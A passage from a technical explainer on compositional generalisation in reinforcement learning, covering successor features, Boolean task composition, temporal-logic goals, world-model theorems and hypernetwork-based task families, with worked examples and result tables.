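The combined policy therefore goes to A or B and gets 5, although going to C is worth 0.9 × (4 + 4) = 7.2. All six values in the table are correct, and the guarantee holds because each stored policy also gets 5. The agent misses C because each value is calculated as if the agent will follow a stored policy after the first move, and neither stored policy goes to C.

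If the agent began at the junction, it would choose C, because moving there is worth 8 immediately and the calculation covers every available first move, including those that no stored policy makes. So generalised policy improvement can find one new move at a time, but it misses a good plan whose first move earns nothing by itself. If the agent learned successor features for its *combined* policy, which does go from the junction to C, the junction would be worth 7.2 and the agent would go there from the start. But the method was supposed to make this extra learning unnecessary.

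The error bound is far too loose to help much in predicting the loss. The longest feature list, (4, 4), has a length of about 5.7, and the new weights are at a distance of 1 from both sets of old ones. The bound is therefore 2 × 5.7 × 1 / 0.1, or about 113, while the actual loss is 2.2. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) measures similarity by the largest difference between two goals' rewards instead of the distance between their weights. That difference is 5 here, which gives a bound of 100.

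*Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* uses a similar contrast to study people. Its test tasks are designed so that a model that re-evaluates only the best strategies from training predicts different choices from a model that evaluates every possible strategy. The first model corresponds to the agent that stored only the A and B policies. If people sometimes plan this way, they should miss options like C too.

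### Experiments with rooms, a robot arm and a grid

Barreto and colleagues first tested the method in a simulated space with four rooms. The agent has to reach a goal in the farthest room, and it picks up any object it passes over. There are 12 objects in three classes. Reaching the goal always gives a reward of 1. Picking up an object gives a reward between −1 and 1 that depends on its class, so the agent should collect some classes and avoid others. The rewards for the three classes change at random every 20,000 steps, which starts a new task, and a full run has 250 tasks.

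The comparison included two other methods. Q-learning, a standard way of learning action values, started each task from scratch. A policy-reuse method stored its old policies and followed them part of the time while learning. Averaged over 30 runs, policy reuse earned about twice as much reward as Q-learning, and successor features with generalised policy improvement earned more than twice as much as policy reuse. Each method used the best settings from a small search.

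The agent kept learning throughout each task, so the scores reflect both its initial behaviour on a new goal and how quickly it improved. To separate the possible causes of the method's advantage, the researchers turned off generalised policy improvement but kept the successor features. This version led policy reuse early on, but the two eventually performed equally well, while the full method stayed ahead. Much of the benefit therefore came from combining policies, and separating features from weights was not enough by itself.

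In the second experiment, a simulated arm with two joints had to move its tip to one of 12 targets. The agents trained on four of the targets for 200,000 steps each and were tested on the other eight. The successor-feature agent quickly reached near-optimal performance on each training target. Its performance on the eight test targets also improved during this training, although it had no policy specifically for any of them.

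This is a cleaner test of new goals than the four rooms, but the agent had help beyond its four training targets. Its features measured how close the tip was to all 12 targets, including the test ones, so throughout training it was learning to predict how near each policy would bring the arm to them. The task code was a list of 12 numbers, with a 1 for the current target and 0 for the rest. Under this code, every test target is √2 away from every training target, even if the two are side by side. With the experiment's discount of 0.9, the error bound is then at least 28, while the total discounted reward can't be more than 10. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing here, and the success must come from the similarity of the movements needed to reach nearby targets.

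The 2020 experiment, first reported in *Fast reinforcement learning with generalized policy updates*, tested combinations of weights more directly. The environment is a 10 × 10 grid with ten objects, each either coffee or food. When the agent picks one up, another appears at a random position. The agent learned just two policies, one for seeking coffee and one for seeking food. The researchers then gave it goals with many different weights, including negative ones, and compared it with Q-learning agents that learned each goal separately.

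The agent behaved reasonably at once when its goal was to seek coffee while avoiding food, although it had never trained to avoid anything. This result held over 100 runs. The one-step calculation helps explain it. If the next square on the way to coffee contains food, moving there brings an immediate penalty, and the agent can step around it and then return to the coffee policy. Q-learning started with a very low score and needed a lot of practice, but eventually overtook the combined policy. Barreto and colleagues point out that the combined policy can also serve as a starting point for further learning, which should let the agent reach Q-learning's final level sooner.

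They report a similar result for a simulated four-legged robot, which learned to walk in three directions and could then walk in any direction. The task suits the method well because speed in any direction across a flat surface is a weighted sum of speeds along two axes, and a policy for a direction in between doesn't have to reach any particular place.

### Which policies to store

The loss in the three-place example comes from having the wrong set of policies. Barreto and colleagues suggest covering the space of possible weights so that every new goal is close to a stored one. They also suggest saving memory by storing a new policy only when its weights are far enough from those of every policy already stored.

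However, the number of policies can grow exponentially with the number of features. Suppose each weight lies between −1 and 1, and we divide that range into four intervals and store one policy for each combination. Three features require 4³ = 64 policies, but 12 features require 4¹², or almost 17 million. The definition of compositional generalisation is meant to exclude this kind of growth. The error bound therefore can't show that a small number of training goals is enough when there are many features.

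In practice far fewer policies may be enough, because one policy can be best for a wide range of weights. In the three-place example, going to C is best whenever the smaller weight is more than about 39% of the larger one, so adding one policy trained for (1, 1) gives the agent optimal behaviour for every pair of positive weights. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) chooses which policies to learn so that their combination is optimal for new goals. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) also looks for a good set of policies to store. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) instead corrects the combined values for differences between the policies.

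A more radical remedy is to replace the separate policies with a single network. It takes the weights as an input, alongside the state and action, and predicts the features that the best policy for those weights would collect. These predictions are called *universal successor features*. The network can in principle represent a policy for every possible goal. But the values for an untrained goal are estimated by the network, whereas in the original method they follow from the formula once the stored successor features are accurate. Coverage is still a problem because the estimates depend on which weights the network trained on and how well it generalizes to the weights between them.

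In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) compare many methods of this type. *Zero-shot* here means that the agent has to act well on a new goal without further training or planning. They point out that this definition leaves open how much calculation the agent may do when it receives the goal. A network that takes the goal as an input does the same amount of calculation however many behaviours it has learned, whereas a search through a set of policies takes longer as the set grows, even though it only selects existing behaviours. They treat the network as zero-shot in the strictest sense and leave open where the boundary lies for the search.

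Some extra search can be worthwhile. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) starts from a network that contains a family of policies and adds a procedure for finding a better one once the goal is known. On a simulated humanoid, this improved on the method it builds on. The network had evidently learned better policies for some goals than that method selected. The fault in the three-place example was different, because no stored policy went to C.

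### Goals that the features cannot express

All the calculations so far assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features. Barreto and colleagues note that this isn't restrictive in principle, since the reward can be one of the features. That works only for goals the designer thought of before training. For later goals, Di Ventura and colleagues describe the usual compromise, which is to choose the weights that predict the reward with the smallest average squared error.

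The compromise can lead an agent to choose the worst place. Suppose that in the three-place environment a new goal gives a reward of 5 for A, 5 for B and nothing for C, as it might for someone who wants either kind of reward but not both. If the three places are equally common in the data, the best-fitting weight is about 0.44 for each feature. The fitted formula then predicts a reward of 2.2 each for A and B, and 3.5 for C. Even after the discount, C appears to be worth 3.2, so an agent with a stored policy for reaching C would go there and earn nothing. More data or more stored policies wouldn't help, because no weighted sum of these two features describes the goal. Adding a third feature that is 1 only at C would solve the problem. Another option is to build goals with "and", "or" and "not" instead of addition.

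*Functional reward encoding*, one of the methods in Di Ventura and colleagues' survey, doesn't use a weighted sum. A transformer turns a sample of states and their rewards into a task code, which the policy network receives as an input. Training covers goals of reaching a certain state, goals with linear rewards and goals whose rewards come from randomly generated networks. The method can therefore represent goals that aren't weighted sums, but it loses the formula for directly calculating an old policy's value on a new goal. How well it works depends on whether the training goals are varied enough to resemble later ones.

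### Features that the agent has to learn

In the grid and robot-arm experiments, the researchers supplied features that matched the goals. Barreto and colleagues also tried learning the features in the four rooms. A Q-learning agent collected data on the first 20 tasks, and a network learned features that could predict the rewards in all of them. The resulting agents still beat the other methods by a wide margin, even though they earned no reward during those 20 tasks. They reached good performance faster than the agent with perfect features, possibly because the learned features were active in more places and gave the agent more to learn from. Adding irrelevant features and random noise lowered performance only gradually. But the inputs included enough information to recover the correct features exactly, which an agent working from camera images can't count on.

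*Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks* (2019) argues for features that separate the independent factors of an environment. Later methods often learn features without rewards. In *Hilbert representations*, which Di Ventura and colleagues also describe, a network places states in an abstract space so that the distance between two states matches the number of steps needed to get from one to the other. *Forward-backward representations* use two networks trained together, one that produces the features and one that predicts how much of each the agent will collect. According to *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), several zero-shot methods share the framework of universal successor features and differ in their choice of features. That choice determines which later goals the agent can represent.

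Learned values can also be too high, and taking a maximum makes this more harmful. If one of ten stored policies has a greatly overestimated value, the agent will choose that policy's action. Barreto and colleagues recognised this risk and kept updating whichever successor features determined the agent's choices. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't correct the overestimate by trying the action. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, for forward-backward representations in a simulated maze, predicted values rose as the datasets became smaller or less varied, while the policies' actual returns were low. The ε in the guarantee covers such errors, but an agent that can't check its predictions can't determine how large ε is.

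### When the environment changes too

Successor features separate the goal from everything else, so they are of limited use when something else changes. If a road closes, the expected distance and coffee on each route are out of date, and new weights can't correct them. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) addresses this by representing the environment's behaviour explicitly as well as the goal. In tests on grids with random movement, universal successor features predicted values with an average error of 0.131, and the new method's error was substantially lower after training on the same four environments. The agent was given the true reward weights and environment parameters, so the tests show only whether it can combine a known goal with known dynamics. An agent in an unfamiliar place would have to estimate the dynamics first.

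In a game, the opponent's behaviour is effectively part of the environment, and it may change when the goal does. *Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games* (Amatya, Ren and colleagues, 2025) extends generalised policy improvement to games in which two players with opposite interests take turns. In a pursuit game, the extended method succeeded more often and found more efficient paths than the baselines. Its error bound, like that of the original method, depends on how similar the new task is to the old ones.

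## Goals written as logical formulas

Combining goals with "and", "or" and "not" instead of adding them lets a person ask for either of two rewards but not both. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman showed how an agent can apply these three words to tasks it has already learned in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The modules are the learned tasks, such as reaching a room at the top of a building, and the task code is a formula such as "top and not left".

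In each task, the agent moves until it ends the episode at one of several goal places. Each move carries a small penalty. The final reward is high if the task includes that goal and low if it doesn't, so we can describe any task by listing its high-reward goals.

### Values that record the goal

Suppose a building has four rooms, and an agent has learned to reach either top room as one task and either left room as another. Its new goal is "top and left", which only the top-left room satisfies. Ordinary action values don't help much because they depend only on the best goal within reach. If the agent is in the bottom-right room, its value for "top" comes from the top-right room and its value for "left" comes from the bottom-left one, so neither value contains any information about the top-left room.

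Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore use an *extended value function*, Q(s, g, a), which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then does its best to finish at goal g. During training, the agent receives a very large penalty for finishing at any other goal, so it learns how to reach every goal, including those the current task doesn't reward. To act, it uses generalised policy improvement, with one stored policy for each goal. The fault in the three-place example, where no stored policy went to C, can't occur if C is one of the goals.

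The agent computes values for a new formula with three rules, which it applies separately to every state, goal and action:

- Q(A or B) = max[Q(A), Q(B)]
- Q(A and B) = min[Q(A), Q(B)]
- Q(not A) = Q(easiest) + Q(hardest) − Q(A)

In the easiest task every goal has the high reward, and in the hardest task none does. The rule for "not" flips a value within the range set by these two tasks, so the best possible value becomes the worst possible, and vice versa.

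### Building "exactly one" from two tasks

Suppose each move gives a reward of −0.1, and the final reward is 2 for a wanted room and −0.1 for an unwanted one. If the agent is six moves from the top-right room, finishing there has a value of 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 if that room is wanted and −0.1 − 0.6 = −0.7 if it isn't. The table gives the values for all four rooms from one starting position.

| | Top-left | Top-right | Bottom-left | Bottom-right |
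|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves away | 12 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Easiest task | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Hardest task | −1.3 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Top (learned) | 0.8 | 1.4 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Left (learned) | 0.8 | −0.7 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| Top or left | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| Top and left | 0.8 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Not (top and left) | −1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Exactly one of the two | −1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 | −0.3 |

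"Exactly one of the two" means "top or left, and not both", so each number in its row is the lower of the corresponding numbers for "top or left" and "not (top and left)". The highest value in that row is 1.4, so the agent goes to the top-right room. For "neither top nor left", the same rules send it to the bottom-right room, which neither learned task rewarded.

Two yes/no attributes distinguish four rooms, and each attribute gives one task to learn. Any set of rooms can be a task, so there are 2⁴ = 16 tasks. Three attributes distinguish eight goals and give 256 tasks, and four attributes give 65,536. An earlier method that could combine tasks only with "or" gets only three tasks from two learned tasks.

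### When the rules are exact

The rules give exactly the values the agent would have learned by training on the new task, provided that all tasks share the same states, actions and effects of actions, their rewards differ only at the goals, and each action has only one possible outcome in a given state. A full Boolean algebra, in which all the usual laws of logic hold, also requires the final reward to have only two possible levels.

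The rules hold because, under these assumptions, the best route to a given goal is the same in every task, and so is the reward collected along it. The value of finishing at that goal is this route reward plus the final reward. Taking the maximum of two such values leaves the route reward unchanged and picks the higher final reward, as "or" requires. The minimum works the same way for "and". The rule for "not" adds the route reward twice and subtracts it once, so the result includes it once, as it should.

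Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the method on a four-room grid and then in a simple video game with six objects (squares and circles in three colours), where the agent saw only the screen image. The agent learned two tasks in the game, collecting blue objects and collecting squares. Without further training, it could collect objects that were blue or square, objects that were both, or objects that were exactly one of the two. In a version of the grid with 40 goals, the agent had to learn seven tasks, compared with 40 for the method limited to "or". Learning extended values takes more experience per task than learning ordinary ones, but only by a constant factor.

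They also relaxed the assumptions in the four-room grid by adding small rewards for being near goals, letting the agent pass through the goals of other tasks without ending the episode, and making it sometimes slip in the wrong direction. Over 100,000 episodes, the policies for most of the 16 tasks were still optimal or very close to it.

### What the agent has actually learned

Every number in the "top" and "left" rows of the table matches the number in the same column for the easiest or the hardest task. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) prove in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* that this always holds under the original assumptions. An agent that has learned the easiest and hardest tasks can therefore work out which goals satisfy a formula, copy their values from the easiest task, and copy the rest from the hardest. It needs just two value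 functions, however many goals there are. The original method needs those two plus about log₂ of the number of goals, or six for 16 goals.

In grids with 4, 8 and 16 goals, this shortcut reached optimal behaviour with less training and combined tasks faster. In the video game, both methods reached similar returns, but the original used more training in total. Learning extra base tasks brought no lasting benefit in any of the experiments.

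This makes it less surprising that the agent can solve 16 tasks after learning two. The agent practises reaching all four rooms while it learns "top" and "left". The method generalises correctly to every held-out formula, but each new task only requires the agent to go to one of those rooms by a route it already knows. Only the choice of room is new, and ordinary set logic determines it.

Taking the maximum can fail when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose that a slide drops the agent into room A or room B with equal probability, and walking to either takes ten moves. For the goal "A or B", the slide is best, with a value of 2 − 0.1 = 1.9, whereas walking is worth 1. But for either goal alone, the slide has a 50% chance of dropping the agent into the wrong room, which incurs the large penalty. The slide therefore has a very low value for each goal. The maximum of these two values is also very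 low, so the agent walks.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that the problem can be much worse, because in some environments with uncertain outcomes every possible set of wanted goals has a different best action. Ten goals then require 1,023 different choices, so no method that picks among a small number of stored policies can be optimal for every set. In their 16-goal grid, both methods stayed close to optimal when the agent rarely slipped, but fell further behind as the probability of slipping rose to 50%. The original method declined more steeply, possibly because it passes errors from one logical operation to the next. The good 2020 results with slipping came from a grid with only four goals.

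### Goals with an order

A Boolean formula describes where the agent should finish, but it can't require the agent to fetch coffee before going to the office. *Linear temporal logic* adds operators for time, including F ("eventually"), G ("always") and U ("until"). The goal "reach blue, then green, never touching red" becomes

F(blue ∧ F green) ∧ G ¬red,

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The inner "F green" applies from the moment the agent is on blue, so it has to reach green then or later. Visiting green beforehand is allowed but doesn't count. The modules are events such as being on a blue square, which the agent needs reliable detectors to recognise. The formula is the task code, and the meanings of the operators supply the combination rule.

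Researchers can also train a network to combine skills instead of giving it a fixed rule. In *Learning to Compose Skills*, Sahni, Tejani and colleagues (2017) trained six skills in a game similar to Pac-Man: collecting or evading a red, green or blue object. They then froze these skills and trained an extra layer to merge two of them for one type of formula, such as "collect this while evading that". On the held-out task of collecting blue while evading green, the agent's average reward was 0.45 before any practice. When it had to collect red while evading both green and blue, the average was 0.01, and it succeeded only about half the time. Both results improved quickly with practice, so the layer was a useful starting point, though it did not combine skills reliably on its own.

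*LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) had more success by using a fixed procedure, called *progression*, to handle the logic. After every move, progression rewrites the formula to contain only what the agent still has to do. The agent gets a reward of 1 when the formula becomes true and −1 when it becomes false, and the episode then ends.

The formula above needs a small change for this purpose. However long the agent stays off red, it might still touch red later, so "never" can't become true after a finite number of moves. We can instead require the agent to avoid red until the task is done:

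¬red U (blue ∧ (¬red U green)).

This formula stays the same when the agent is on an empty square. It shortens to "¬red U green" when the agent reaches blue, and becomes true when the agent then reaches green. If the agent touches red before finishing, the formula becomes false. The remaining formula contains everything relevant about the past, so the agent doesn't need a memory. Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that a policy based on the current state and remaining formula can do as well as one that uses the full history.

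### Unseen and longer formulas

The main test environment was a 7 × 7 grid with 12 different letters, each in two places. Some tasks required the agent to complete several sequences of letters, which it could interleave in any way, and others also included letters to avoid. The first type has more than 5 × 10³⁹ possible tasks and the second more than 970 million, so nearly every test formula was new. Further tests used longer sequences and more sequences at once than training did. The table shows average total rewards, where 1 means that the agent always succeeded.

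| Agent | New formulas of familiar size | Longer sequences | More sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordered letters** | | up to 15 instead of 5 | up to 12 instead of 4 |
| Graph network with progression | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent network with progression | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| Recurrent network without progression | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| One subgoal at a time | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
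| **Letters to avoid** | | up to 6 instead of 3 | 3 instead of 2 |
| Graph network with progression | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Recurrent network with progression | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Recurrent network without progression | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 |
| One subgoal at a time | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

Length generalisation was much better here than on SCAN, partly because of progression. Once the agent has completed 10 of 15 letters, the remaining formula is no longer than those it trained on. Without progression, the network has to keep track of its position in the formula. The recurrent network, which processes the formula as a string of symbols, did badly on long sequences even with progression. The graph network follows the formula's tree structure, passing information from each part to the operator that contains it. Even this network had trouble with a third simultaneous sequence when there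 were letters to avoid, perhaps because it had trained on at most two sequences at once.

All these tests use letters the agent knows from training. They therefore measure new combinations and greater length, but not new modules.

### Why one subgoal at a time is not enough

The "one subgoal at a time" agent in the table receives as input which letters would advance the task immediately and which would ruin it, but not what comes afterwards. This input doesn't grow with the formula, so the agent has little trouble with long formulas. But it is *myopic*, meaning it can make choices that later turn out badly.

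Vaezipoor and colleagues show this with two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent. Both rooms have a blue square, but one also has a red square and the other a green one. The task is "blue, then red" or "blue, then green", with equal probability. Reaching either blue square completes the first subgoal, so a myopic agent has no reason to prefer one room and gets stuck in the wrong one half the time. An agent that considers the whole formula always succeeds.

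A myopic agent usually still succeeds but takes a longer route. On the ordered-letter tasks, the myopic agent and the graph network both succeeded every time, but their discounted rewards were 0.40 and 0.47, respectively. With the experiment's discount of 0.94, this means the myopic agent took about 15 moves and the graph network about 12.

These failures show a difficulty that the Boolean tasks didn't have. In the Boolean tasks, the best route to a final room is the same in every task that ends there, so the agent can learn it once. But the best way to "reach blue" depends on what the agent has to do next. A stored skill for reaching the nearest blue square is therefore not a good module for longer tasks, even if it does that perfectly.

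### Turning a formula into a list of routes

The graph network in LTL2Action still has to learn how to interpret formulas. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) assigns more of this work to an algorithm. It first converts the formula into a *Büchi automaton*, a diagram whose states record progress towards the goal. A run satisfies the formula if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. For a goal that the agent can finish, the automaton stays in an accepting state once the goal is achieved.

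The algorithm then lists the possible paths to an accepting state that the run can keep revisiting. It describes each path as a sequence of events to reach and events to avoid on the way. For "reach green or yellow, never touching blue", the two sequences are to reach green while avoiding blue and to reach yellow while avoiding blue. A network estimates how well the agent would do on each sequence from its current position, and the agent follows the best one. If blue areas surround green, the agent can choose yellow before setting out. Because the network receives the whole sequence, an agent that must reach blue and then green can also choose a blue square close to the green one it needs next.

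The agent trains on random sequences of events to reach and avoid, never on formulas. The sequences start as single events and become longer and harder. Jackermeier and Abate tested the agent on 16 complicated formulas in three environments. They compared it with LTL2Action and with GCRL-LTL, which learns a policy for each subgoal and combines them by searching the automaton. The results below are success rates averaged over the formulas in each environment.

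| Environment | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of letters | 62% | 94% | 99% |
| Robot among coloured zones | 62% | 87% | 93% |
| Flat area with overlapping regions | 59% | 58% | 97% |

LTL2Action did much worse on these formulas than on its own tests. One likely reason is that they arranged the operators in less familiar ways, which its network had to interpret directly. DeepLTL instead uses an algorithm to turn every formula into the kind of sequence its policy was trained on. DeepLTL also found shorter routes. On one formula in the letter grid, DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL both succeeded every time, but DeepLTL averaged 9.5 moves and GCRL-LTL averaged 25.6.

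The automaton also allows goals that never end, such as visiting blue and green over and over. On one such task in the letter grid, DeepLTL completed an average of 17.8 rounds per episode, compared with 6.7 for GCRL-LTL. LTL2Action can't handle these goals because the formula never becomes true.

### What success on many sequences requires

An agent that plans several steps ahead seems to need more knowledge of its environment than one that considers only the next step. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this claim in *General agents contain world models*. A *world model* here is an estimate, for every state and action, of the probability of each possible next state. The theorem shows that an observer can work out such a model from the choices a sufficiently competent agent makes when given different goals.

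The environment must have a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that don't change over time. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other. It must also observe the full state and follow a deterministic policy. Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or several such sequences joined by "or". On every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible. For example, if δ = 0.1 and the best possible agent succeeds 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

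The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.5, the maximum error is 0.1 for a perfect agent on goals of up to 51 subgoals. The bound is the same for an agent half as successful as the best possible if it can manage 101 subgoals, so long goals can make up for a high failure rate. The bound is less informative about rare events, because an error of 0.01 is small for a probability of 0.5 but very large for one of 0.001.

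The proof uses goals that amount to bets. Suppose we want to know how often pressing a button opens a door. We offer the agent a choice between two tasks. In both, it presses the button ten times, returning to it after each attempt. The agent succeeds at the first task if the door opens at most r times, and at the second if it opens more than r times. If the true probability is 30%, a perfect agent chooses "more than r" when r is 0, 1 or 2, and switches to "at most r" when r is 3. We can infer from this switch alone that the probability is between about 26% and 36%. More attempts would narrow the range. An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

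The theorem gives no useful bound for single-step goals, and Richens and colleagues prove that no useful bound is possible for agents that care only about the next state. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to produce the desired state, but its choices needn't reveal how likely that action is to succeed.

In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they trained agents on random experience, then recovered the probabilities from the agents' choices. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The average error in the recovered probabilities was still low, and it fell as the agents became competent at longer goals, at roughly the rate the theorem would predict. This suggests that good average performance may be enough in practice, at least in small environments.

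Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. This is right in the sense that a competent policy must contain the information in a world model. But the theorem doesn't imply that designers must build in a model or train one separately, since it applies regardless of how the agent learned. It also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, as they acknowledge. They suggest that the knowledge needed for a few simple tasks could in principle support success on any task. However, the agent would also need a way to use that knowledge, and a learned model may be wrong in the situations that a new goal involves.

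The theorem explains even less about how agents come to generalise, because it assumes that the agent succeeds on the relevant goals. The proof needs only n of these goals, so an agent that had memorised the right behaviour for each one would meet the requirement, as would an agent that had learned reusable parts. The procedure would recover an equally accurate model from both.

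## Ordinary networks trained on more combinations

Successor features, logical task algebras and automata all rely on a combination rule that researchers chose in advance. Redhardt and colleagues tested whether an ordinary network can learn such a rule if it trains on enough combinations. They used a multilayer perceptron, a simple network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. It receives an input and a description of the task as one list of numbers, and nothing in its design separates the two.

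The tasks come from a *hyperteacher*, a second network that generates the correct answers. It has M modules, each of which is a 16 × 16 matrix of random weights with its own 16 biases. A task code picks up to K modules at strengths between 0.5 and 1. Leaving out the biases, the correct output for an input x is

y = Ω ReLU(z₁Θ₁x + z₂Θ₂x + …),

where Θ₁ is the first chosen module, z₁ is its strength, and Ω is a final matrix that all tasks share. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A network that produces another network's weights from a task code, as this one does, is called a *hypernetwork*.

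The student network has to learn all this from inputs and correct outputs. The standard version has four hidden layers of 1,024 units, or about 3.2 million weights, while a teacher with 16 modules has fewer than 5,000. The student trains on a steady supply of fresh inputs, so memorising individual examples is useless, but it has plenty of room and could still memorise each training task instead of learning the rule.

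The researchers measured success by R², the share of the variation in the correct outputs that the student's answers account for. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always answering with the average, and a negative score is worse than that.

### More modules and more training tasks

Redhardt and colleagues varied the number of modules from 8 to 32 and held out between 12.5% and 99% of the tasks. Scores on held-out tasks improved when the researchers held out fewer tasks. Scores also improved when the task family had more modules or allowed more of them in each task, even though both changes make the family more varied.

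Part of the explanation is that a fixed share of a larger family contains much more evidence about each module. The table shows this for tasks of up to three modules with 90% held out, ignoring differences in strength.

| Modules | Possible combinations | Training combinations | Average number of training combinations per module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92 | 9 | 3 |
| 16 | 696 | 70 | 12 |
| 32 | 5,488 | 549 | 50 |

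The researchers also counted how many training tasks the student needed to reach an R² above 0.95. This number grew more slowly than the number of tasks in the family. Their chart includes families of 100,000 tasks, but its scale for training tasks ends at 2,000. They conclude that the network can meet their definition of compositional generalisation, which rules out exponential growth in the number of training tasks needed. The results are consistent with that conclusion but can't establish it, because the number could grow more slowly than the family and still grow exponentially. This would happen if, for example, the family became eight times larger at each step while the number of training tasks needed doubled.

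Given enough training tasks, larger students consistently did better. This is encouraging because the extra capacity could have gone into memorising them. A transformer needed fewer training tasks than the multilayer perceptron. A teacher with three hidden layers made the tasks noticeably harder, but more training tasks still helped.

The same pattern appeared in a grid world where the network had to choose the best action for a combination of up to three of 16 preferences. When given the task code, it chose correctly 92% of the time on held-out combinations. Combining preferences is harder than adding matrices, as the bread and cheese example suggests.

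"Scaling" here refers mostly to the number of combinations. A single run with the hyperteacher took 4–10 minutes on one graphics card.

### Six ways to describe a task

Besides the task code itself, the researchers tried five less direct descriptions of the task. They used 16 modules, and each task combined up to three of them. The two middle columns show how well a linear formula could recover the task code, first from the description and then from the activations in the student's third hidden layer. The last column gives the student's R² on held-out tasks.

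| Description | Code from description (R²) | Code from third layer (R²) | Success on held-out tasks (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code itself | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| The code after a fixed random rotation | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| An instruction in words | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The code after a fixed, reversible network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| The code with its intervals shuffled | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
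| Examples of inputs and outputs | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The rotation mixes all the modules into every number of the description, but this made no difference. Shuffling is more disruptive because it divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and rearranges them, so strengths of 0.6 and 0.7 might become 0.2 and 0.9. The student still succeeded, although some of the nonlinear descriptions required a larger network.

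A linear formula predicted the code from the examples less accurately than guessing the average, but predicted it quite well from the student's third layer. The student had evidently converted the examples into something close to the code. In the grid world, indirect descriptions lowered accuracy from 92% to 82% with the reversible network and to 84% with shuffling. The researchers couldn't test examples there because the input would have been too large.

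### A small network that can represent every task

A plain network can succeed on the whole family only if some setting of its weights does so without a separate entry for each combination. Redhardt and colleagues prove that such a setting exists by constructing it. The first part of their network adds up the chosen modules' weights, which takes a number of units proportional to M. The next part multiplies these summed weights by the inputs. ReLU units can't multiply exactly, but they can approximate a curve with straight segments. It is enough to approximate squares, because

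ab = [(a + b)² − (a − b)²] / 4.

For 0.6 × 0.5, this gives (1.21 − 0.01) / 4 = 0.3. Ten segments approximate the square of any number from 0 to 1 to within 0.0025, and doubling the number of segments cuts the largest error to a quarter.

The whole network needs on the order of 1/√ε + M units to keep the error at or below ε. The modules are added before any multiplication, so the number of multiplications doesn't depend on M. Going from 16 to 32 modules doubles the second term but increases the number of combinations of up to three modules almost eightfold.

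This theorem doesn't show that training will find these weights instead of ones that memorise the training tasks. The researchers suggest that networks tend to find simple solutions, and that the general rule becomes much simpler than memorising the whole family as M grows. That is plausible, but the student only has to memorise the training tasks. In the table's example with 32 modules, storing a separate matrix and set of biases for each of the 549 training combinations would take about 150,000 numbers, less than 5% of the student's weights. The student therefore learned the rule even though it had room to memorise the training tasks.

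*On the specialization of neural modules* describes a family of datasets for which non-modular networks could always represent a systematic mapping but never learned one through gradient descent, the standard training procedure. Modular networks learned one, provided their modules perfectly separated the structure of the data. The analysis uses a simplified setting, but an experiment in which an image network labelled handwritten numbers from 0 to 999 supported it.

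### Missing, disconnected and rare modules

Whether more training tasks help depends on which combinations of modules they contain. Redhardt and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the tasks, again with 16 modules and up to three per task. Performance suffered when one module was missing from training (a failure of compositional support) and when the modules formed two groups that never occurred together (a failure of connected support).

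They also tested two kinds of imbalance. In one training set, every task contained at least one module from a small popular group, and this caused no trouble. In the other, a few unpopular modules each occurred in just one training combination, alongside common modules, and performance dropped noticeably. Earlier studies had attributed failures of this kind to imbalance between modules, but these results suggest that the cause is too little exposure to the rare ones.

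The unpopular modules satisfied both support conditions. A student that has learned the common modules should in principle be able to subtract their contribution from the one combination that contains an unpopular module, just as one score for "push blue" was enough to determine the value of blue. But a network can instead memorise that combination as an exception, which takes little capacity. Training tasks that meet the support conditions therefore contain enough information, but a network may need more than the minimum to use it.

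### Reading the task code from inside the network

The formulas in the third column of the earlier table measure *linear decodability*, how well a weighted sum of a network's activations can recover the task code. The researchers fitted each formula on training tasks and tested it on held-out ones. Decodability was high in students that generalised well and low in those that generalised poorly.

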